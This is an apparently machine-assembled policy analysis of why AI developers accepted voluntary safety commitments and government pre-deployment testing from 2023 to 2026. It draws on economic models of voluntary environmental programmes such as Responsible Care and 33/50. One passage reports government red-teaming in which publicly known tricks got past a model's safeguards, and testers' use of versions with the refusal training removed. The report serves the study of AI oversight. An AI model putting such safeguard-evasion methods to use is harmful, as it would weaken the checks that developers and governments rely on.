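# Voluntary AI safety commitments and pre-deployment testing agreements: why developers accepted them quickly

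## The question, the institutions and the rival explanations

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises that AI developers make to governments, with no penalty of their own for breaking them. Under pre-deployment testing agreements, a developer lets a government body examine a model before the public can use it. Since July 2023, the largest developers have accepted both from the US and UK governments. The arrangements mostly cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

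The speed with which developers accepted the commitments needs explaining. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies, several of them direct rivals, had agreed to one set of promises, according to the Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the US privacy group EPIC, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It dates the promises to just two months after the White House began its push for responsible AI.

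Binding rules took longer. In its fact sheet on the July commitments, *Biden Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House also promised to pursue bipartisan legislation. Almost exactly three years later, six House members from both parties introduced a bill to oversee frontier models, according to the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill was still waiting in committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Some states acted sooner, though California's governor vetoed one frontier-model bill before signing a narrower one.

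A company can sign a promise faster than a legislature can pass a statute, which needs committees, votes and definitions that a court can apply. That explains part of the contrast, but not why Google, Meta and OpenAI, which compete for the same customers and staff, would all make the same promise when each was free to refuse.

### The two institutes and what testing involves

Two government institutes test models before release. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* dates the start of its evaluation team to November 2023, when it was the UK AI Safety Institute, and its change of name to 14 February 2025. It began testing unreleased models after an agreement at the Bletchley Park summit, and later reported "real engagement" from the leading companies. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the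 Department of Commerce, grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented this as the same core mission under a new name. The institute was renamed again in 2026, and its current mandate appears under the new name in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That mandate includes guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, so the institute both tests American developers' models and defends those developers abroad.

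In 2024, for example, the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers four subjects: biology, cyberattack skills, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Staff asked the model questions, gave it tasks to carry out with software tools, and had experts watch it work. They also red-teamed it, deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The model solved 32.5% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. Publicly known tricks got past its safeguards in most cases. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024.

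Access goes mainly to the institutes' own engineers and scientists. In the US, evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements now allow testing in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

What testers can learn depends on which version of the model they receive. If a model refuses a dangerous request, they cannot tell from the refusal alone whether it could have fulfilled it. The AI Security Institute therefore asks for two versions: the one meant for the public and a "helpful-only" one that has not been trained to refuse. It also wants to switch safeguards off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). NIST reports that US developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. Even so, the model can change between testing and launch, and in their report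 on OpenAI's o1 the two institutes warned that an updated version might give different results. Neither institute certifies models, and NIST (2024) told readers not to take the findings as a sign that a system was safe or fit for release.

Time is the scarcest resource for testers. The UK institute has sketched three tiers of testing. Automated checks take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality control and reporting. A standard round with some manual work also takes one to two weeks, and a deep examination by experts can take several weeks. Companies have often allowed less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UK institute and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI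 treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In his executive order of June 2026, President Trump asked for about a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

### The arrangements from 2023 to 2026

The signatories have changed over time. In September 2023, eight companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, made promises much like those made that July. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* noted that none would be punished for breaking them. The list of signatories to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had grown by February 2025. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) names the heads or founders of six companies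 in its account of the accord that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Of the original seven companies, only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among those six.

The second half of 2026 was the busiest period. The June order led to a review framework in August. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the order as free of any mandatory licensing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the framework, though the public has not seen the text. In December, the companies and the administration's AI task force set dates for the accord's goals (*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, Political Wire, 2026).

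| Date | Arrangement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies give the White House a first set of commitments | Associated Press |
| 12 September 2023 | Eight more companies make similar commitments | The Verge |
| November 2023 | Developers and governments agree on testing at Bletchley Park | AI Security Institute |
| 21 May 2024 | Developers agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul | UK government |
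| 29 August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI sign testing memoranda with the US institute | NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* |
| 5 May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements with the US institute | NIST |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump orders a framework for voluntary review before release | Mitchell |
| 4 August 2026 | Companies agree to the review framework | Nolan |
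| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign an accord on internal controls and outside audits | Rugaber and colleagues |
| 3 December 2026 | Companies and the task force set the accord's first deadlines | Political Wire |

### Four explanations

**Low added cost with reputational benefit.** On this account, companies sign because the promise requires little beyond what they already do and because signing earns them trust. Added compliance cost is the cost of keeping a promise beyond what the company does or would do anyway. Reputational benefit is the gain in trust among customers, staff, investors, officials or the public. Some evidence has supported this account from the start. WilmerHale's law firm memo *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) noted that many AI companies already practised red-teaming when they promised it. Three years later, Semafor's *White House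 silent on public release of its AI framework* predicted that the August framework would mirror evaluations already under way. But the burden of testing depends on its terms. Charnock and colleagues list the staff needed to oversee it, the risk of leaked trade secrets and launch delays among its burdens, and all of these tend to grow as testers get more time and deeper access.

**Expert agreement.** On this explanation, companies and officials adopt a practice because specialists in AI safety and governance recommend it, including specialists who otherwise disagree. The best evidence would be support measured among these specialists. A recommendation from one institute or group of researchers is weaker evidence, since evaluators have an interest in more evaluation.

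**Regulatory threat.** Companies may sign because they expect a binding and costlier rule, which a promise could delay or soften. Binding rules have usually been a real possibility. The 2026 accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps". Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the US institute's agreements of May 2026 came a day after news that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended voluntary testing without ruling out a law. But companies have other ways to soften a rule. Mitchell writes that President Trump put off signing a broader version of the June order, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and from technology executives.

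This report treats avoiding regulation as a separate cause, although a company's lawyers might well see it as one more benefit to the company. If a delayed law were counted as a benefit alongside a better reputation, the cost explanation would include the regulatory one, and no evidence could distinguish them. The two explanations also have different implications, because a company that signs for its reputation should still want to sign when no bill is expected.

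Under the **national-security demand** explanation, governments want to know what a model can do for a hacker or a weapons maker, and companies agree to testing because they don't want to refuse a security agency. The June order gave the National Security Agency classified benchmarks to administer, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from supplying its newest models to any foreign national, and the company shut them off for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. A security order against a single company belongs under this explanation, while the prospect of a general rule for developers belongs under regulatory threat. The two are sometimes hard to separate because the same officials can threaten both.

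The four explanations predict different things about the record:

| Explanation | Measures chosen | Measures weakened | Who signs | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low added cost with reputational benefit | Practices that most signatories already follow and can show off | Whatever delays a launch, exposes secrets or ties up staff | Companies already close to compliance, and companies short of trust | Those that stay cheap, or that outsiders can check |
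| Expert agreement | Practices that specialists rank highest, even at a high price | Practices that specialists dispute | Developers whose leaders accept the specialists' case | Those that specialists think matter most, even when nobody is watching |
| Regulatory threat | Milder versions of rules under discussion | Penalties, licences and fixed thresholds | Companies that the rule would cover | Most of them while a law looks likely, fewer once it does not |
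| National-security demand | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Public disclosure and measures on wider social harms | Developers of the most capable models | Access for the home government, ahead of foreign institutes and the public |

Some early evidence does not fit neatly into a single row. In September 2026 Anthropic left the UK institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time, as national-security demand from Washington would lead one to expect. Yet ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier. Nolan's sources say that the August framework leaves out open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. These include the Chinese models that, by her account, worry Washington most. A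 voluntary scheme can cover only developers who are willing to join, however strong the security motive behind it.

### Why cheap and popular measures settle nothing

If a measure costs companies almost nothing and specialists also endorse it, the cost explanation and the expert explanation both predict that it will appear in the agreement, so its appearance favours neither. Red-teaming in 2023 is probably such a case. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of the evidence's probability under one to its probability under the other. If red-teaming had a 90% chance of adoption under both explanations (an invented figure), the ratio would be 1 and the odds wouldn't change.

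A costly measure that experts strongly endorse does far more to distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the chance that companies adopt it is still 90% under the expert explanation, but only 20% under the cost explanation. If they adopt it, the odds shift by a factor of 4.5 towards the expert explanation. If they don't, the odds shift by a factor of 8 towards the cost explanation, under which the chance of non-adoption is 80% rather than 10%. Cheap measures that few experts endorse would also help distinguish the two.

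Two of the explanations can overlap. A commitment may have required little change in 2023 because specialists had persuaded companies to adopt the practice some years before. Expert agreement would then be the underlying reason that companies found it easy to sign. So it matters when and why signatories adopted a practice, as well as whether they had it when they signed. The time from proposal to signature also helps distinguish the explanations, since a text that demanded real changes should take longer to negotiate. Other useful evidence includes the clauses that drafters dropped along the way and what companies did after signing.

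The length of the testing window helps distinguish between the explanations, because evaluators want more time and longer testing burdens developers. The window for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less than a week, which fits the cost explanation much better than the expert one. But the June 2026 order allows up to 30 days, which is 20 to 22 working days and about the same as in the European code. We would expect such an increase from national-security demand, but not from cost and reputation alone. However, the 30 days are a maximum, reduced from 90 in the earlier draft.

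## Why companies joined earlier voluntary programmes

US chemical makers and electric utilities signed voluntary promises to clean up long before AI developers made theirs. Economists and management scholars have since compared the companies that signed with those that didn't, studying what companies gain by signing and how often they keep their promises.

Most of the theory fits into one inequality. A company signs when

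**R + qL > kC**

R is the reputational benefit of signing, in dollars. L is what a binding rule would cost the company, and q is how much the company expects its own signature to lower the chance of that rule. The expected saving from avoided regulation is therefore qL. C is the added cost of keeping the whole promise, and k is the share of the promise, from 0 to 1, that the company expects to keep.

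Suppose, hypothetically, that a company values the good publicity from signing at $4 million. A binding rule would cost it $50 million, and it thinks signing lowers the chance of that rule by 10 percentage points, which is worth another $5 million. Signing is therefore worth $9 million. If keeping the whole promise costs $12 million, a company that means to keep all of it will refuse. A company that expects to keep less than 75% of it will sign, because doing so would cost less than $9 million.

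A company will sign quickly when the cost side is small, either because it already does what the promise asks (small C) or because it doesn't intend to do it (small k).

### How weak monitoring attracts signatories

A company chooses k partly by considering what would happen if outsiders found out that it broke its promise. Suppose exposure would cost the company in the example $20 million. If outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering the breach, breaking the promise costs $4 million on average, compared with $12 million to keep it. Signing brings in $9 million, so the company signs, does nothing and comes out $5 million ahead on average. If the chance of discovery is 80%, breaking the promise costs $16 million on average, so keeping it would be cheaper. But keeping it still costs more than signing brings in, so the company doesn't sign.

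A rival might have the same figures, except that it already follows most of the practice and could keep the promise for $3 million. It would sign and comply whether monitoring was weak or strong. Both companies therefore sign under weak monitoring, though only the rival complies, while under strong monitoring the rival is the only signatory. The weakly monitored programme has more members but worse average performance.

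A stronger threat of regulation changes what the reluctant company does only if monitoring is strong. If signing lowered the chance of the rule by 20 percentage points instead of 10, the benefit of signing would be $14 million, and under strong monitoring the company would now sign and comply. Under weak monitoring, it would still sign and do nothing.

### The threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), a companion to their 1998 article *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, models the regulatory threat in more detail. In the model, a regulator and a polluter can reach an agreement while legislation remains possible. With a single company, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides, but how much pollution it removes depends on how likely the law is. To use invented figures again, a company facing a 50% chance of a law that would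 cost it $10 million would accept voluntary measures costing up to $5 million, or up to $8 million if the chance were 80%.

When several companies are involved, each has a reason to leave the effort to the others, because all of them benefit if the law is never passed. In the inequality, q is close to zero for a small company in a crowded industry. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that a sub-group of companies would still have reason to join under the threat of an emissions tax.

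*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models pressure from the public instead of the regulator. Consumers must organise to win a law, which takes resources, so companies cut pollution beforehand by enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile. Data on toxic releases fit this model, since companies cut their releases when membership of conservation groups, the paper's measure of the threat, rose. The threat of a law can therefore lead companies to change their behaviour as well as sign commitments.

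*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) offered nearly the opposite account of agreements in which a government gives companies publicity and modest technical help. On this account, such agreements may be weak tools that officials use when political opposition has made a tax impossible. The timing of signatures could help distinguish the two accounts, because companies trying to head off a law should sign when one looks likely, whereas under Lyon's account they could sign when a law has no chance.

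Like the AI commitments, most such promises are unenforceable. Glachant, in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, found that unenforceable agreements can still do better than legislation when lobbyists have great influence over Congress and neither the company nor the regulator heavily discounts the future. A company that cares little about the future has little reason to keep a promise now to avoid a law later.

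### Responsible Care and Climate Challenge

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade body, created Responsible Care in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Every member had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed procedures but let companies set their own targets. Members assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. The association had never expelled a member for falling short by the time King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

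King and Lenox followed about 1,500 companies and 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that US plants must report to the federal Toxics Release Inventory. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and sector. Large and well-known companies joined more often, as did companies that polluted more than their sector's norm.

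Membership did not make companies improve faster. In regressions comparing the two groups, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant in a stricter test that compared each company with its own record, but that test relies on little data because only companies that joined or left during the period can affect it.

King and Lenox suggested that a common standard can act as a "smoke screen" by making careless companies look like careful ones. On a kinder reading, members may have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions also fell by nearly half over the decade, and non-members' reductions sped up after 1990. King and Lenox thought the programme might have helped by drawing outside attention to companies that had not joined.

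Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme to reduce greenhouse gases, looks more like the AI commitments, because the US Department of Energy negotiated it with electric utilities in the mid-1990s and launched it at a ceremony with senior officials. The Clinton administration had been considering a system of tradable emission credits, and the department wrote that a voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". Utilities could leave at any time without penalty.

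Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large investor-owned utilities. Of these, 62 signed at the ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 stayed out. Utilities that chose to join might have cut emissions anyway, so they first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or never. They then used those estimates to explain its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000. Early joiners cut their emission rate by an estimated 14.1%. The estimated cut for all participants together was 1.6%, which was not statistically significant. Late joiners did no better than utilities that never signed.

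Early and late joiners differed before they signed. Early joiners had helped to negotiate the terms. They operated in states whose members of Congress voted for more environmental measures, they spent more on regulatory proceedings, and they had invested more in pollution controls. Late joiners had invested less in these controls than even the utilities that stayed out. But staying out had become awkward. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group listed Virginia Power among the worst polluters, partly because it had not joined.

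Early joiners had a low C and faced a high threat of regulation. Late joiners fit a low k better, since they gained the reputation while changing little. The utilities that signed first also cut emissions the most, so a quick signature is poor evidence of an empty promise. Delmas and Montes-Sancho did not test whether the programme held off regulation.

### The dispute over 33/50

The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 33/50 programme aimed to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% and then 50%. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* explains that companies were free to abandon their pledges, although many submitted detailed timetables. The EPA also promised participants no relief from inspections or penalties. Innes and Sam (2008) quote the agency's description of the programme as "enforcement neutral" and contrast it with the later Performance Track programme,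 which offered less frequent reporting and more flexible permits. Without such benefits, 33/50 should have appealed mainly to companies that wanted a better reputation or feared future rules.

Researchers disagree about whether the programme worked. According to a review by the EPA (2016), Khanna and Damon found in 1999 that participants reduced toxic emissions more than non-participants did, though they missed the programme's overall goals. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), like an earlier paper by the same pair, found little evidence of any difference. They noted that participants could count reductions made before the programme began. A company could therefore have met part of its pledge before it signed, which lowered C.

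*Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, by Bi and Khanna, reached a more favourable result than earlier studies, using data on which individual plants took part rather than which companies did. Participating plants cut their releases significantly faster between 1988 and 1995. The effect shrank when Bi and Khanna used company-level records, so the earlier results may have been disappointing partly because they counted plants that never took part.

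### What outside audits changed

ISO 14001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, requires a plant to set up a system for managing its environmental effects. An outside auditor must approve the system before the plant is certified. The results are better than those for Responsible Care. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining the programme improved their compliance with government regulations. Their *Covenants with weak swords* studied more than 3,000 major sources of air pollution and found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than the others.

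An audit raises k, because a plant must do some of the work to get its certificate. It can also raise R, because a certificate is worth more when careless plants find it harder to get. Potoski and Prakash see this shared reputation as the advantage of joining over doing the same work alone. But they call the standard's monitoring and sanctions weak, and its auditors examine a plant's management system rather than its pollution. Comparing certified and uncertified plants also cannot isolate the effect of the audit, because the certified plants both adopted the standard and were audited.

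King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a stronger enforcer, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear operators police their own safety. The institute twice revealed its assessment of an operator to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. It had few members, and regulation limited competition between them. AI developers are also few, but they compete hard.

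King later concluded in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, together with impartial checks. Bryden's (2012) review of voluntary agreements found that some of the most effective are the least voluntary, with sanctions for non-compliance and real disadvantages for those who stay out. The chemical industry moved some way towards outside checks. According to its reply to critics in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it had by then replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

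### Signs of low-cost signing

These programmes suggest several signs that signing required little of a company. Outsiders can look for them without knowing what executives intended. Each sign has another possible explanation, so one alone is weak evidence.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The promise sets procedures, not results | Responsible Care | Nobody can yet measure the results well |
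| Work from before the programme counts | 33/50 | Officials want to reward companies that acted early |
| Companies report on themselves | Responsible Care, Climate Challenge | Qualified outsiders are scarce, or companies have secrets to protect |
| Breaking the promise carries no penalty | Responsible Care, Climate Challenge, 33/50 | Officials lack the legal power, or antitrust law restricts what an industry body can do |
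| Late signatories had done less beforehand | Climate Challenge | Late signatories are newer or poorer |
| Signatories improve no faster than others | Responsible Care | Companies outside the programme copy its practices |

The last sign is the most informative and the hardest to look for in AI. Delmas and Montes-Sancho could compare participants with 49 utilities that never joined. When nearly all the leading AI developers sign, there are almost none left to compare them with, and six or seven companies are too few for a regression anyway. King and Lenox also relied on emissions data that plants had to publish by law, and they warned that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible". AI developers have no equivalent duty to report how dangerous their models are each year in common units.

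Companies also have more reason to sign when the group is small. One signature out of seven can affect the chance of a law far more than one out of 1,500, so q is larger for a leading AI developer than for a typical chemical company. Refusal is also more conspicuous, and Delmas and Montes-Sancho note that a company that stays out of a small group risks censure and possibly retaliation from the others. AI developers may therefore sign quickly even when a promise is fairly burdensome, so speed is weaker evidence of a light burden than it would be in a large industry.

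The cost of keeping an AI safety commitment can also change quickly after signing. A company that promises to test every new model must spend more on testing if it releases models more often, so a commitment that costs little at signing may cost much more two years later.

The evidence from earlier programmes applies better to public commitments than to pre-deployment testing. Responsible Care and Climate Challenge relied on companies' own reports, while the UK and US institutes run their own tests. This makes the institutes more like ISO 14001 auditors, although they do not grant or refuse certification.

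## The White House commitments of July 2023

The White House announced its first AI safety commitments from developers on 21 July 2023, 78 days after a meeting with four chief executives on 4 May. Vice President Harris led the meeting with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google, and President Biden dropped in. According to the readout from the White House (2023), they discussed how open companies should be about their systems, how to check that a system is safe, and how to protect it from attackers. The executives promised only to keep engaging with the administration, but all three subjects reappeared in the July commitments.

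The companies then asked for a further meeting on cybersecurity, which the White House hosted, according to the fact sheet reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). On 20 June the White House announced that officials were working to secure commitments from leading AI companies. Senior officials were meeting on AI two or three times a week, according to a line from the announcement quoted in MeriTalk's *Biden Preps to Develop Decisive Actions on AI*. Fortune (2023) reported that the office of Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, was preparing the government's next steps. The seven companies announced their promises 31 days after the 20 June announcement, and by then the administration had also consulted 20 other governments.

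It is less clear who wrote the text. The White House published it without naming the drafters, and OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprints it, noting that the White House published it first. Neither document shows how much of the wording came from officials and how much from companies. Some outsiders felt excluded. One objected to a "closed-door deliberation", according to Claims Journal (2023). Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory, complained in an NPR report that people with a financial stake in AI were leading the conversation (Michigan Public, *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*, 2023).

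Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection, told reporters, "This is supercompetitive and we wouldn't come together under other circumstances." Because the companies signed together, none of them had to accept a burden that its rivals escaped.

### Sixteen signatories

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seamans noted in *Making Sense of Tech Companies’ AI Commitments to the White House* that Apple and Elon Musk's xAI were absent. The linguist Emily Bender told Tech Brew (2023) that Nvidia and IBM might be missing because they did less to promote the idea that chatbots are a step towards human-level AI. Nvidia and IBM signed seven weeks later.

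The administration announced a second group of eight signatories on 12 September 2023. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. This group was more mixed than the first. Palantir and Salesforce, for example, mainly sell software to other organisations, and Scale AI mainly supplied data to model developers. Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

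### The eight commitments

Experts thought from the start that the commitments already matched company practice, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, a syndicated New York Times report. The newsletter item *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* also suggested that companies might already be following most of them. But some of the eight promises, set out in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), were much easier to keep than others. The estimates of added cost below are judgements based on the document's wording and on earlier practice, not on company accounts.

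1. Companies promised to red-team major new models, using both their own staff and independent experts. They were to pay attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication (a model making copies of itself) and societal harms such as bias. Many companies already practised red-teaming, as WilmerHale noted. OpenAI had asked outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. A basic exercise therefore added little cost, but tests for every danger on the list would have added a good deal more.

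2. Companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and to set up or join a forum for developing common standards. The forum "can facilitate" such sharing, but no company had to hand over any particular finding. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. Given the timing, they had probably planned it before they signed. Joining a forum is cheap, whereas giving real findings to rivals or officials could be costly. Ee and O'Brien also saw a possible gain for the companies, since White House approval might ease fears that cooperation on safety would break antitrust law.

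3. To protect unreleased model weights, companies were to limit access to staff who needed it, store the weights securely and set up a programme to detect insider threats. That programme had to be "consistent with" the protection a company gave its most valuable trade secrets, so each company's existing practice set the standard. As the Times report observed, companies had an interest in protecting this property anyway. The added cost was low on that reading. Security strong enough to stop a foreign government would cost far more, and Microsoft had just learned how hard that was. A week earlier it had been dealing with hackers backed by the Chinese government, who had apparently obtained one of its closely guarded keys.

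4. Companies promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, either through new prizes or by adding AI systems to their existing "bug bounty" schemes. OpenAI had opened such a scheme in April 2023. The added cost was low, because each company could decide how much to pay and which weaknesses counted. Paying for every successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) would have been more expensive.

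5. For AI-generated audio and images, companies agreed to develop watermarks or other marks of origin, along with tools for checking whether their own systems had made something. The promise applied only to systems introduced after a company had developed its watermark, and it had no deadline. Adobe and Microsoft had helped to found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops a standard for labelling media, in 2021. The added cost was moderate for companies that made images or sound and zero for companies whose models produced only text.

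6. Companies were to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities and limitations, its suitable and unsuitable uses, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of safety tests. They could hold back findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. OpenAI had already published a long "system card" of this kind for GPT-4. Such a report costs little to write, though it can do commercial damage if the results are bad.

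7. The promise to prioritise research on societal risks included a pledge to "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children. It set no budget and no minimum number of staff. Large technology companies already had teams working on these subjects, so the added cost was close to zero.

8. Finally, companies agreed to support AI that helps with problems such as climate change, cancer and cyberattacks, and to support education and training for students and workers. Google's DeepMind had already released AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Companies hope to make money from many such applications, so they would have done much of this work without a promise.

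Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies did not promise to watermark text and set no rules for deciding when to publish a model's weights. The companies also did not promise to let test results determine whether they released a model, so a company could discover a serious danger in red-teaming, report it and release the model anyway without violating the wording of the commitments.

The Times report called the rules "largely the lowest common denominator", as one would expect of a single text that seven rivals had to accept. Meta let anyone download some of its most advanced models and most of the others were more reluctant to do so, so a rule on publishing weights would have forced one side to change. The lack of a promise on text watermarks may have a more innocent explanation, since text is technically harder to mark. Ee and O'Brien could not tell whether technical or political obstacles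 were the reason. Without an early draft to compare, it is also impossible to tell whether officials asked for these measures and did not get them, or never asked.

Established companies may also have signed to gain an advantage over newcomers. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, told NPR that large companies like such arrangements because they expect the rules to favour them. A promise cannot raise costs for a start-up that hasn't signed it, so large companies would gain this advantage only if the promises later became law or a condition of doing business.

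### The models that the promises covered

Five of the eight commitments (red-teaming, weight security, bounties, watermarking and public reports) applied only to models "in scope", which the July text defined as generative models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. It gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The five commitments therefore covered no publicly available model when the companies signed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) said they would apply only to the next generation.

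This postponed most of the burden. The wording was also ambiguous, because "current" could mean July 2023 or the date of each later release. If the frontier moved with each release, the five promises would not cover a new model slightly weaker than a rival's. If it stayed at GPT-4's level, they would cover nearly every leading model of the following years. The list of named models favours a fixed threshold, but the text doesn't explicitly set one.

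The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which the September signatories accepted, applies to any model more powerful than the best one its own developer has produced. This was stricter than the July wording for companies such as Cohere and Stability AI, which might never have overtaken GPT-4 and so might have had no obligations under the earlier text.

Other changes made the September text easier to comply with. Companies had to consider each red-teaming danger only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Red-teaming and information sharing also had to be consistent with contractual obligations, so a confidentiality agreement with a customer could justify withholding information. The text also included a new sentence recognising that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. These edits suggest that the second group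 negotiated, or that officials adapted the text to suit companies that did not build frontier models.

Both versions include an expiry clause, under which the companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called the July text a first step towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argued in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that this step must lead to binding rules.

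The companies therefore faced a threat of regulation, but its effect is hard to isolate. The Times report described them as trying to "forestall, or shape" new rules and to show that they took the risks seriously. Lawmakers had introduced bills that would require a licence to release AI systems, though Congress was far from agreement. The companies could hardly have expected their signatures to stop regulation, since Biden promised an executive order and legislation on the day they signed. Shaping future rules was a more realistic goal. Altman had also urged lawmakers to regulate the industry, and OpenAI now argues that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

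### Enforcement through consumer-protection law

Zients told NPR that the administration would use "every lever that we have" to enforce the promises, but the White House did not explain what those levers were. The most plausible one was Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated a company's failure to keep a public promise as a violation. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine thought a company that broke its AI commitments could face the same charge, and noted that the FTC had said it would watch what generative AI companies told the public.

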